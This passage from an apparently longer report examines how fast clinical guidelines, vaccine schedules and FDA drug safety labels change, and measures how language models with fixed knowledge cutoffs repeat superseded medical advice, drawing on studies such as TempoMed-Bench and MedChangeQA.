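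Omissions are hard to interpret, since a committee may drop a recommendation because it was wrong or because it belongs in a different document. In the NICE updates, the most common recorded reason for deleting a recommendation was that it fell outside the guideline's scope. The 9.2% is therefore the safer estimate of superseded advice, and the full 20% is an upper limit. Both figures measure the loss from one version to the next, and those versions were at least eight years apart for any guideline from 1998.

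The committees were more likely to keep recommendations that had stronger evidence behind them. They kept 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on one trial or observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. The lower figure for opinion matters because so many recommendations rest on it. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines*, which covers 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024, reports that 46.0% of recommendations were based on expert opinion and only 14.1% had the highest level of evidence.

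The COVID-19 guidelines show the opposite pattern. Recommendations based on quantitative evidence lasted a median of 321 days, compared with 739 days for those based on the committee's consensus. This is probably because several large trials had already settled many cardiology questions, whereas researchers were still testing the COVID-19 recommendations that had trials behind them. An operator can use a recommendation's evidence grade to decide what to check first in a mature field, but the number of trials under way is probably a better guide in a new one.

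Outright reversals of guidelines are rare. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) searched 30 years of guidelines from 20 societies and found 129 topics with at least two versions, but only 11 reversed recommendations. It counted a reversal only if the newer version advised against the old practice without recommending a replacement, which excludes the common case where a better drug replaces an older one.

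One of the 11 reversals concerns pentoxifylline, a drug for severe alcoholic hepatitis. The American College of Gastroenterology suggested considering it in 2010, and the European liver association recommended it for some patients in 2012. Both withdrew their support in 2018 after more trials found that it did not improve short-term survival. New evidence accompanied ten of the reversals. The exception was a 2011 guideline on acute liver failure, which recommended against a type of heart catheter that the 2005 edition had supported. Neither edition cited a study for its advice on the catheter.

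There seems to be no comparable count for cancer guidelines, although cancer treatment changes quickly. *Guideline adherence of tumor board recommendations in lung cancer* reports that Germany published a lung cancer guideline in February 2018 and the next version in December 2022, and that treatment advanced greatly in between. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres, reviews each active guideline at least once a year. *Levels of evidence and grades of recommendation* reports that the share of recommendations with the highest level of evidence in European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) guidelines fell from 37% in the first versions to 30% in the current ones. If the cardiology pattern holds for cancer, newer cancer advice may go out of date sooner, but nobody has tested this.

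Set side by side, the estimates differ mainly in what ends a recommendation's life.

| What researchers followed | What counted as the end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 US federal guidelines | The guideline was out of date | Half after 5.8 years |
| NICE guidelines | The guideline was out of date | Half after 5 years |
| 113 Spanish recommendations | A new study could justify a revision | 22% after 4 years |
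| 619 US cardiology recommendations | The next version weakened, reversed or omitted it | 20% between versions |
| 205 COVID-19 drug recommendations | NICE revised or withdrew it | Half after 335 days |

### When official bodies disagree

All these counts assume that a recommendation is either current or not. The *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* states the cardiology societies' rule that a guideline is current until a later publication updates or supersedes it. The Spanish researchers instead called a recommendation out of date as soon as decisive evidence appeared. The two tests would have given different results for tight glucose control from 2009 to 2011.

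Two official bodies can also make different recommendations at the same time. For breast cancer, the NCCN added drugs such as capivasertib and sacituzumab govitecan to its recommendations before the survival data were mature, according to *Association of the European Society for Medical Oncology Magnitude of Clinical Benefit Scale Scores with Guideline Recommendations in Breast Cancer*. ESMO and the American Society of Clinical Oncology review drugs more slowly and withhold their strongest endorsement until they judge the evidence mature.

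The US childhood vaccine schedule is a harder case. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services called for cutting recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, after a review found that the United States recommends more than "peer nations" such as Denmark. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopted the change in early January 2026. The review compared national policies, which does not show that any of the vaccines works less well than doctors had thought. CIDRAP's *Trump executive order directs CDC to ‘realign’ childhood vaccine recommendations*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes what followed. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept its own schedule. In March, a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had not followed proper procedures, and the federal recommendations from before June 2025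 came back into force.

The dispute continued through the year. In May, the president ordered the CDC to review the December assessment and take steps to match it. A second presidential order in August backed fewer vaccines and called for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three. CIDRAP's *An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles* reports that no company makes the separate vaccines for the US market, and that 30 states had stopped relying solely on the CDC's recommendations by 11 August. In October, appeal judges questioned the legal basis of the court order that had halted the health secretary's appointments to the vaccine advisory committee, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. A judge in California had already allowed a separate challenge to the cuts to proceed, according to Law360's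 *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

A later knowledge cutoff can make a model less accurate when a guideline change is reversed. At the end of April 2026, the 17-vaccine schedule was back in force because a court had set aside a reduction to 11. A frozen model with a May 2025 cutoff would have been trained on the 17-vaccine schedule. One with a January 2026 cutoff would also have been trained on the reduction, but not on the later court ruling.

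Survival analysis also works poorly when recommendations are withdrawn and later restored, because it assumes that a recommendation ends only once. A researcher who followed the federal schedule month by month would record six lost recommendations in January 2026, but one who compared only May 2025 with April 2026 would record none. A researcher who followed the paediatricians' schedule would also record none.

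A guideline body can also stop issuing advice. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, reports that the Food and Drug Administration had approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, while the CDC's vaccine recommendations had stalled. Judged only by the CDC's own updates, its existing advice would look very stable over that period, whether or not new evidence had appeared.

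Official wording can also change. After the government revised its COVID-19 vaccine guidance for clinicians on 23 September, CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* compared the new text word for word with the May 2025 version. An operator who saves dated copies of official pages can make the same kind of comparison and then decide which edits affect patients.

Before measuring a revision rate, the operator has to choose whose advice counts in which place, and check whether a court order or a dispute affects it. For childhood vaccines in the United States, a tester needs at least two answer keys, one for the federal schedule and one for the paediatricians', both dated. The tester can mark an answer as up to date if it correctly states the position of the body it names. An answer that presents either schedule as the only one would fail in a state that follows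 the other.

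## Measuring how fast drug safety labels change

Drug labels are in one respect easier to track than guidelines, because a US prescription drug has one official label at a time, while medical societies can publish rival advice on the same disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also keeps a dated public record of most safety changes. Deciding which changes matter is harder. The label of a fairly new drug changes almost once a year if every edit to a safety section counts, but boxed warnings and safety withdrawals occur about once for every 40 years that a drug spends on the market.

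### How a label changes after approval

The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has less than a one in ten chance of including a single case. Such effects are discovered after approval, when far more people take the drug for far longer.

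Doctors, patients and manufacturers send the FDA reports of suspected harm from drugs. The agency can also study insurance claims through its Sentinel system, which covers millions of patients. If the evidence is strong enough, either the manufacturer proposes new label wording or the FDA asks for it. A study of 22 drugs approved in 2008 found that, over ten years, the FDA started nine of the ten changes to boxed warnings but only 43 of the 134 changes to the lists of adverse reactions. Some of these changes were prompted by a related drug, because the FDA often applies a warning to a whole class of drugs at once.

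The boxed warning comes first on the label and covers risks that can kill or permanently disable. Contraindications list the patients who must not take the drug. Warnings and precautions cover other serious risks, and adverse reactions cover all side effects, many of them mild. Separate sections cover drug interactions and use in groups such as pregnant women or people with kidney disease.

### What the FDA's public database covers

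The FDA lists safety label changes since January 2016 in a public database searchable by drug or date. According to the FDA's *Drug Safety-related Labeling Changes (SrLC) Database Overview*, it includes changes that companies started and changes that the agency required, in every safety section from the boxed warning to the patient leaflet. The agency gives no yearly total with the database, and there seems to be no recent published count, so operators who want one have to search by date and count the results.

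The database leaves out changes to approved uses and doses, and it does not cover generic drugs, vaccines, blood products or medicines sold without a prescription. The missing changes to approved uses matter most in cancer. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early on preliminary evidence. Eleven later lost the use for which they were first approved, but only two drugs had a withdrawal for safety reasons. An operator who watched only the safety database could miss most of the lost uses, and a model could keep recommending the drugs for those uses.

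The database's gap in coverage of generic drugs can also matter. Exenatide, a diabetes drug, is now sold in the US only in generic versions, so a new warning on its label would probably not appear in the database.

The FDA underlines added and revised text in each entry. Deleted warnings leave nothing to underline, so anyone who collects only the underlined passages will tend to miss risks that were removed from labels.

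### Counting every change, and counting the serious ones

Researchers studied how often the safety sections of drug labels change, using FDA records of 382 drugs from January 1997 to April 2016. Of these, 135 had gone through one of the agency's faster routes for development or review. The researchers could match 96 of the 135 with a drug of the same class that the FDA had approved by the standard route within three years. In these 96 pairs, the faster-route drugs had 0.94 safety changes per drug per year, and the standard-route drugs had 0.68. The rates count each section separately, so a revision that changes two sections counts twice.

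These averages don't show what share of labels change each year. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) followed 214 drugs for rare diseases for a median of 6.7 years and found 641 safety changes, an average of three per drug. But 31% of the drugs had no changes, compared with about 5% if the changes had fallen at random. This is partly because some of the newer drugs had not been on sale for long, but the changes also cluster. Drugs meant for long-term use had nearly three times as many changes in their first five years as other drugs, and drugs that started with a boxed warning had about twice as many.

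Serious changes are much rarer. Of the 641 changes in the study by Fan and colleagues, 453 affected warnings and precautions and 48 affected a boxed warning. Only eight drugs gained their first boxed warning, while 23 others had an existing one strengthened, so the 48 changes overstate the number of new dangers. The FDA briefly suspended sales of one drug, ponatinib, because of blood clots, and withdrew none.

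The clearest comparison comes from *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues, 2025), which tracked both kinds of warning on the same 37 cancer drugs, all on the market for at least ten years. Over ten years, the average number of warnings and precautions per label rose from 5.1 to 8.5. The average number of boxed warnings rose from 0.65 to 0.97, an increase about a tenth as large.

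The drop is even larger in a broader group of drugs. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 events: 61 new or stronger boxed warnings, three safety withdrawals, and 59 safety communications, which are public alerts from the agency. Over roughly 2,600 combined years on the market, that is about 0.047 events per drug per year, or 0.025 without the alerts. The lower figure is about one-thirtieth of the rates for any safety change, although the two studies covered different drugs.

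| Drugs followed | Any safety change | Boxed warning or safety withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 96 matched pairs | 0.94 per drug per year (faster routes), 0.68 (standard route) | No separate yearly rate |
| 214 rare-disease drugs (Fan and colleagues) | 69.2% of drugs | 14.5% of drugs |
| 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval (Mooghali and colleagues) | 69.2% of drugs | 11.5% boxed warning, 3.8% withdrawal |
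| 37 targeted cancer drugs (Stefanovski and colleagues) | 3.4 more warnings per drug in ten years | 0.32 more boxed warnings per drug in ten years |
| 222 new drugs (Downing and colleagues) | Not counted | 0.025 per drug per year |

The shares of drugs in the table fall only about fivefold because a drug counts once whether it had one minor change or nine. Planning staff time requires the number of changes, while estimating how many drugs a model is wrong about requires the share of drugs.

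If a model gives advice on 200 fairly new drugs, its operator should expect, at the published rates, 136 to 188 changes to safety sections and about five boxed warnings or withdrawals a year. One pharmacist could check the five closely. For the rest, it makes sense to look first at contraindications and drug interactions, since these most directly affect what a patient should take.

### When serious changes come, and to which drugs

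Reviews and guidelines go out of date fastest in the first year or two, but serious label changes tend to come later. Downing and colleagues found that 30.8% of drugs had at least one safety event within ten years of approval. Among those drugs, the median time to the first event was 4.2 years, and half of the first events came between 2.5 and 6.0 years. For a drug approved in January 2024, that range would run from mid-2026 to early 2030. A model with a 2025 cutoff would have learned about such a drug mostly from its trials and the publicity around its approval, before most serious safety problems would be reported.

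Labels for cancer drugs with accelerated approval change sooner. Mooghali and colleagues found that 36 of the 52 drugs they studied had at least one safety action by April 2025, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions were new warnings and precautions, which 33 drugs received. Six drugs received a new boxed warning, and four of those drugs already had one.

Stefanovski and colleagues found that 30 of the 37 cancer drugs they studied gained a new warning or precaution five or more years after approval, and nine gained one after more than ten years. Only two drugs received a new boxed warning that late. Both kinds of warning were added more slowly as the drugs aged.

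Other studies find broadly similar totals after accounting for differences in definition. In a 2014 count by Christine Cheng and colleagues, reported in The Hospitalist, 75 of 522 new drugs (14%) received a boxed warning after approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal over 25 years, and that half of new boxed warnings come within seven years. The 30.8% from Downing and colleagues is higher, despite covering a shorter period, largely because it includes safety communications.

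Downing and colleagues found that drugs for psychiatric illness had 3.8 times as many serious events as other drugs, after adjusting for other factors. The ratio was 2.2 for drugs with accelerated approval, and 1.9 both for biologics, which are made from living cells, and for drugs approved close to the FDA's own deadline. In a news report on the study, Janet Fricker writes that, before adjustment, 60% of psychiatric drugs had a serious event, compared with 21.4% of drugs for cancer and blood diseases. The 21.4% is compatible with the 36 out of 52 that Mooghali and colleagues found for cancer drugs, because most of their drugs had only a new entry under warnings and precautions, which Downing's team did not count.

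All of these studies begin with newly approved drugs, but many of the medicines that people ask models about are decades old. Labels for older drugs also change. The Sentinel Initiative's *FDA Safety Communications & Labeling Changes*, which lists changes that drew on Sentinel data, includes a skin cancer risk for the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide and dosing errors with oral methotrexate. But nobody seems to have measured how often older drugs' labels change, and applying the 0.68 to them would probably overestimate the rate.

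### A warning removed and a warning added

Semaglutide and related drugs mimic GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. Doctors prescribe them for type 2 diabetes and for weight loss. In 2026 the FDA moved to remove one warning from some of their labels and add another to all of them.

The labels of the weight-loss drugs Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound had included a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour since approval. The FDA had based it on reports about older weight-loss medicines. The versions sold for diabetes had no such warning, although they contain the same active ingredients. Wegovy and Ozempic, for example, are both semaglutide.

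In July 2023 the FDA began to investigate reports of suicidal thoughts among users of GLP-1 drugs. Its first look at the trials found no link, but there were too few cases to be sure. It then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in anxiety, depression or psychosis. It also compared insurance claims for 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or a drug from another class, and found no increase in self-harm. On 13 January 2026 the FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the warning.

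The second warning concerns NAION, a loss of blood flow to the optic nerve that can permanently damage sight in one eye. In July 2024, researchers at a single eye clinic reported that diabetic patients on semaglutide had about four times the risk of those on other drugs. The FDA's follow-up found a much smaller effect, if any. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) reports that the agency pooled 126 trials with 134,253 patients and found only 15 probable cases, ten of them in people taking a GLP-1 drug. The rates were 6.4 cases per 100,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs and 3.8 on the comparators. That is about one extra case for every 38,000 people treated for a year, and with only 15 cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

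Results from insurance data were mixed. Patients on GLP-1 drugs had a higher risk of NAION than patients on one older class of diabetes drugs (ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.02 to 2.01). Compared with another class, the ratio was 1.19, and the confidence interval included 1, meaning no difference. *In Brief* (2026), from the independent drug bulletin The Medical Letter, notes that the mechanism is unclear and that people who take these drugs often have other risk factors, such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Even so, on 9 November 2026 the FDA required a warning about a potential increase in risk on every drug in the class (*MedWatch Alert*, 2026).

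A frozen model with a cutoff at the end of June 2025 that answers questions in December 2026 would probably repeat the suicide warning for Wegovy, since that warning was on the label throughout its training period. It might mention the 2024 eye study, but its training data would not include the FDA's current requirement for an eye warning across the class. The old suicide warning could put off someone with obesity and a history of depression who would benefit from the drug. Without the eye warning, a patient who wakes up with blurred vision in one eye might not realize that the drug could be involved. The FDA wants such patients to report the symptom immediately and advises doctors to consider stopping the drug if NAION is the cause.

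### Boxed warnings on hormone therapy

Hormone therapy relieves hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. The FDA added a boxed warning to its labels in 2003 in response to the Women's Health Initiative trial, according to AJMC's *FDA to Remove Black Box Warnings From HRT, Debate Ensues* (2025). On 10 November 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the FDA would start removing the broad warnings.

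*FDA approves labeling changes for six menopausal hormone therapy products* (Eglovitch, 2026) dates the first approvals to 12 February 2026. The revised labels drop the boxed statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. By then, 29 companies had submitted proposed changes, so for some time women taking similar products could have had different labels depending on the manufacturer. An operator who marked the old warning as superseded from the day of the announcement would have been wrong about every product for at least three months.

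The labels still list the risks. According to an FDA statement reprinted in Skyscape's *Hormone Replacement Therapies Can Help Women with Bothersome Menopausal Symptoms* (2026), the agency did not ask companies to remove cardiovascular disease and breast cancer from the warnings and precautions section. Oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body also keep their boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining. The Medical Letter reports that the new labels include the trial's results for women aged 50 to 59 and recommend considering treatment for moderate to severe hot flushes before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. A model that mentions a boxed warning for breast cancer is out of date, and one that has learned only the headlines could wrongly tell a woman that the FDA found hormone therapy free of that risk.

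The FDA says that millions of women have avoided hormone therapy since the early 2000s because of fears about cancer and heart disease. In 2020, about 41 million US women were aged 45 to 64, but only about 2 million women of roughly that age received a prescription, according to the FDA's announcement of the new labels. The gap is far larger than the number of women who missed out on treatment, because many have mild symptoms or a medical reason not to take hormones. The old boxed warning also wasn't the only source of fear, since the trial itself had received wide publicity.

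Prescriptions have risen since the label change, but doctors and patients had evidently begun to change their minds before the agency did, so it is unclear how much the label mattered. EMARKETER's *Hormone therapy prescriptions climb after safety label change* cites data from the health analytics company Truveta showing a 26% rise among women aged 45 to 54 between July 2025 and February 2026. The same data show that use had roughly doubled since 2023, and the boxed warnings were still in place for most of that time. Aubrey (2026), in *Why the 'mad scramble' to fill hormone therapy prescriptions for menopause*, also describes steady growth over several years, which she attributes to evolving evidence of safety and new ways of taking the hormones. Urology Times (2026) reports that the FDA attributes the higher demand for oestrogen patches only partly to the label.

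Not everyone agrees with the new labels. Consultant360 reports that some health organisations urged caution about the benefits and risks, and the Medical Letter would welcome long-term safety data on the hormones women commonly use now. A tester can mark a model's statement about the label as right or wrong, but whether a particular woman should take hormones is a matter of judgement.

### Why warnings rarely come off

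The FDA's removal of these warnings is unusual. The researchers who compared the faster and standard routes also read 67 changes to boxed warnings, and only three described a lower risk. Stefanovski and colleagues found that the number of boxed warnings fell for four of their 37 cancer drugs, including bevacizumab and ipilimumab, and rose for ten.

One reason is that early trials tend to make drugs look safer than they are. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics*, which compares first and updated reports of the same cancer trials, concludes that the safety results available at approval systematically understate harm. Later evidence therefore tends to add warnings. The other reason is money and staff. The Hospitalist points out that a boxed warning can lag months or years behind the evidence because reviewing it takes up FDA resources, and that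 it may never change if the manufacturer thinks softening it is not worth the cost.

A model that learned an old label will usually be missing a newer warning. Less often, it will repeat a warning that regulators have dropped, and this can affect a very large number of people, as with hormone therapy and weight-loss drugs. Because regulators are slow to remove warnings, even a model that quotes the current label word for word may be more cautious than the evidence supports.

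### The same drug under other regulators

Regulators acted on the eye risk at different times. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded on 6 June 2025 that NAION is a very rare side effect of semaglutide, affecting up to one in 10,000 users, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Eye disorder is a ‘very rare’ side effect of weight-loss drugs*. The UK regulator, the MHRA (2026), updated its semaglutide information on 5 February 2026. Australia's regulator issued a warning for the whole class on 23 July (Attwooll, 2026). The FDA followed in November, 17 months after the EMA.

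The EMA and FDA differed in their advice as well as their dates. The EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) tells patients to stop semaglutide if NAION occurs. The FDA asks doctors to consider stopping the drug unless the benefits clearly outweigh the risk. The EMA called NAION a side effect of semaglutide, while the FDA described it as a potential risk of the whole drug class.

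The FDA and Australia's regulator, the TGA, both wanted consistent labels on suicidal thoughts across the GLP-1 drugs, but they made opposite changes. The FDA asked for the warning to be removed from the three drugs that had it. The TGA aligned the warnings about a potential risk across the class, in a notice linked from its *GLP-1 RAs and rare vision disorder*. The label relevant to a patient who asks a model whether Wegovy can cause suicidal thoughts therefore differs between Sydney and Chicago.

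These cases show differences in timing, but they don't give a European rate of change to compare with the American ones. Fan and colleagues mention the nearest equivalent, a study of 74 rare-disease drugs approved in Europe between 2002 and 2014, which found evidence of serious adverse events for 86.5% of them. That study searched academic databases for reports of harm instead of counting label changes, so its figure is not comparable with the 69.2% in the United States. A European operator could use the American rates to plan how much checking to do, but would need to take the actual changes from European labels.

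## Finding out how old the model's knowledge is and which old advice it still gives

Developers publish the date a model's training text ends, so one can count how many of these changes in medical advice came too late for the model to learn. Finding out which old advice the model still gives requires testing it, and the published tests cover only older models.

### Cutoffs, releases and retirements in late 2026

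Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, its release date as 1 September 2026 and its earliest possible retirement date as 1 September 2027. If the training text ran to the end of June, the model's knowledge was two months old at release. A clinic that keeps using the model until the earliest retirement date will by then be relying on knowledge that is 14 months old.

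The table gives the same calculation for six models that customers could still use on 5 December 2026. The dates for the Claude models come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, *Models overview*, *Claude Fable 5* and *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives its dates on Amazon's cloud platform. OpenAI publishes GPT-4o's shutdown date, and Vladika and colleagues report its cutoff. Where a developer names only a month, the calculation uses its last day.

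| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Retirement | Knowledge age on 5 December 2026 | Knowledge age at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2027 at the earliest | 5 months | 16 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (on Amazon) | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2027 at the earliest | 7 months | 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2027 at the earliest | 10 months | 16 months |
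| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months | 17 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | No date announced | 16 months | Unknown |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 14 January 2027 | 37 months | 38 months |

A customer who always moves to the newest model can keep the model's knowledge less than a year old. If the customer waits for the retirement notice, the knowledge will usually get more than 16 months old, and it can get much older. For example, a company that built a symptom checker on GPT-4o in 2024 can run it on the same model until mid-January 2027, more than three years after the training text ended.

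Some products will stay on old models for even longer. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates, and Amazon Bedrock and Google's service set different ones. Open-weight models, such as the biomedical BioMistral 7B from February 2024, have no retirement date. There seems to be no public count of medical products by the age of their models, so an operator who buys one should ask the vendor for the exact model version.

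### Checking the stated cutoff

For each Claude model, Anthropic gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as well as the date its training data end. The two dates can differ because the data usually contain little about the last few months they cover, since websites, textbooks and later articles have had little time to discuss new developments. The dates are the same for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated a model's knowledge cutoff by measuring how well it predicted the words of versions of the same document from different dates, such as revisions of a Wikipedia article. A model predicts text better if it resembles what it saw in training, so the version it predicts best indicates when its knowledge of that source ends. These effective cutoffs often differed from the ones developers had stated, partly because newly collected batches of web pages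 contain a lot of old text, and partly because the software that removes duplicates from training text can leave several near-identical old versions in place.

An operator with an open-weight model could do the same with saved versions of a drug label or guideline. Developers of closed models often don't release the word probabilities this requires, so operators of those models have to ask about dated events instead. Recent label changes make good markers, such as the European decision on semaglutide and NAION (June 2025), the US announcement on hormone therapy (November 2025) and the FDA's request to drop Wegovy's suicide warning (January 2026). If Claude Fable 5 gets the June and November events right but misses the January one, its working cutoff for drug safety is probably near the end of 2025. One event per quarter is too few to be sure, because a model may know about a famous notice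 but not a minor one from the same week. Ten or more per quarter would give a usable estimate, though the cutoff may differ between drug labels and, say, paediatric guidelines.

### A sudden jump in accuracy on one guideline

Two groups have measured how accuracy changes around a model's knowledge cutoff, and they found different patterns. The simpler test, in *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, uses the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. The researchers compared the versions of 25 August 2021 and 26 June 2023, extracted the recommendations that had changed, and automatically generated 363 multiple-choice questions about them. Every model got the same questions and prompt.

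The newer models GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all scored above 90%, far higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training text ends before June 2023. The researchers conclude that the gain came from more recent training text, not model size. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026), a later version of the work, reports the same figures and conclusion.

The design doesn't fully support that conclusion. The newer models had later cutoffs, but they were also better in general, and Llama 3.3 70B has about five times as many parameters as Llama 2 13B. A stronger model might score higher on any set of medical questions. Adding questions about recommendations that stayed the same from 2021 to 2023 would help separate the two explanations. If the older models matched the newer ones on those questions and fell behind only on the changed ones, their earlier cutoffs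 would be the likely cause.

### A steady decline across hundreds of guidelines

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested many guidelines instead of one. To build their question set, TempoMed-Bench, they began with 23,195 papers that had "guideline" in the title or article type. They used a language model to pick out the real guidelines and match each one with earlier versions from the same organisation, which gave 3,411 series. For the series with full text available, a model listed the recommendations that had changed, and another model checked that both versions dealt with the same patients and the same decision. Each of the 721 remaining changes became a question.

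Each question describes a patient, names a guideline and its year, and asks what that guideline recommends. The five options are the newer advice, the older advice, two plausible but wrong answers, and "I don't know". The researchers also asked each question with the options rearranged, because models sometimes favour an option because of its position in the list.

GPT-5 chose the newer advice 70.7% of the time, the outdated advice 15.1% and one of the two other wrong options 2.9%. The rest of its answers were invalid or "I don't know". Of its medically wrong answers, 84% were the outdated advice, compared with the third expected if it had picked among the wrong options at random. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 64%. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on changed guidelines, but a larger share of those mistakes are former recommendations, which are harder for a reader to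 notice than nonsense.

The paper also gives GPT-5's accuracy as 79.7%, which matches the same results with the invalid and "I don't know" answers left out. Of the remaining answers, 17% are outdated. Anyone comparing two tests has to check which answers each score includes.

When Guan and colleagues grouped the questions by the year of the newer guideline, accuracy fell roughly linearly as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at any model's cutoff. Vladika and colleagues found something similar with Cochrane reviews, where average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. The models they tested had cutoffs in 2023, so the cutoff can't explain a decline that began six years earlier.

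### Why the two results differ

The COVID-19 test compares models' scores on a single guideline, while TempoMed-Bench compares each model's performance on guidelines from different years. A test with only one guideline change and a few models from before and after it can show a jump in scores but not a gradual trend.

The choice of subject probably matters as well. Few guidelines have had as much coverage as those for COVID-19, and this one went from version 5 to version 11 in 22 months, so many of the changes would have been in circulation well before June 2023. GPT-4o's training text ended only four months after the last version, but it would have included a good deal about the changes. A revised Korean obesity guideline or a Spanish rectal cancer guideline, both in TempoMed-Bench, gets far less attention. Text about it builds up over years as other articles cite it, so the training data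 of a model trained two years after its publication includes less about it than that of a model trained ten years after.

GPT-5 and GPT-4o both scored over 90% on the COVID-19 test, but on TempoMed-Bench GPT-5 scored 71% and GPT-4o scored 45%, though GPT-4o answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the TempoMed-Bench questions.

The lack of a drop at the cutoff is more surprising, because a model cannot have read a guideline that did not yet exist. It may have read the trials behind it, though, since committees often take a year or more to act on a trial. It may also have picked the newer option because it looked better, which is a weakness of the test. Either way, an operator can't rely on the cutoff to separate what a model knows from what it doesn't. The stated cutoff is a fair guide for famous changes, but accuracy on ordinary guidelines in small specialties probably starts to slip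 several years earlier.

### Eight models on reviews whose verdict changed

Vladika and colleagues built MedChangeQA from the 512 Cochrane questions whose verdict changed. Each question is about whether a treatment works, and the possible answers are supported, refuted or not enough information. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict. Two people, one of them a physician, then checked all 512 verdicts by hand and corrected any errors. The models being tested were given only the question.

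Eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025 gave the outdated verdict in 32.0% (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek V3) of cases, with GPT-4o at 39.4%. A model that guessed at random among three answers would give the outdated one a third of the time, so these figures are less alarming than they sound.

Another problem is that "not enough information" is more common among the outdated verdicts than the latest ones, so a cautious model that always gave that answer would appear badly out of date. A model that always answered "supported" would match 43% of the latest verdicts and only 30% of the outdated ones. Llama 3.3's answers fitted the latest verdicts best relative to the outdated ones, which could mean that it had learned more recent medicine or just that it answers "supported" more often.

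Vladika and colleagues also scored each model against the old verdicts and then the new ones, using an F1 score, which rewards getting all three kinds of verdict right. Six of the eight models did better against the old verdicts, but by less than five points, and all of the scores were close to the 33 that random guessing would give. The best evidence for outdated memory comes from the researchers' reading of the models' explanations, which often cited old reviews. The test shows that these models were poor at recalling review verdicts in general, but it is weaker evidence that they preferred the old ones.

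All these results come from models that are now old. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in any of the three tests, leaves the company's standard service on 11 December 2026. Nobody seems to have published a closed-book test of superseded medical advice on the models people were using by the end of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. Those models are much stronger at most tasks and probably score higher on all three tests, but it is unknown how much of their remaining error is superseded advice.

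### Why training text favours old advice and benefits

Older reviews get more mentions in the training text, as the counts in the Dolma collection showed, but the MedChangeQA results give some reason to doubt that training a model on more medical literature would help. BioMistral and PMC-LLaMA had extra training on PubMed, the main index of medical articles, which includes the Cochrane reviews that the questions came from. But they gave the outdated verdict in 37.1% and 37.3% of cases, about the same as the general models. PubMed keeps the old version of a review alongside the new one, so extra training on it repeats both. Both models are small, however, and a larger one might make better use of the same text.

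A different imbalance affects drug safety. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, found that ordinary reference text mentions what a drug treats more often than who must not take it. For each of 574 drugs, they drew three approved uses and three contraindications at random from a medical database, then searched the drug's Wikipedia article and 40 PubMed abstracts for the name of each condition. They found 29.0% of the uses and 15.9% of the contraindications.

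Famous drugs have longer articles, so the researchers compared uses with contraindications within each drug. Suppose an article names two of a drug's three uses and one of its three contraindications. The odds of being named are two to one for uses and one to two for contraindications, so the odds ratio is four. Across all 574 drugs, the combined odds ratio was 2.19. The official FDA labels included uses and contraindications equally often.

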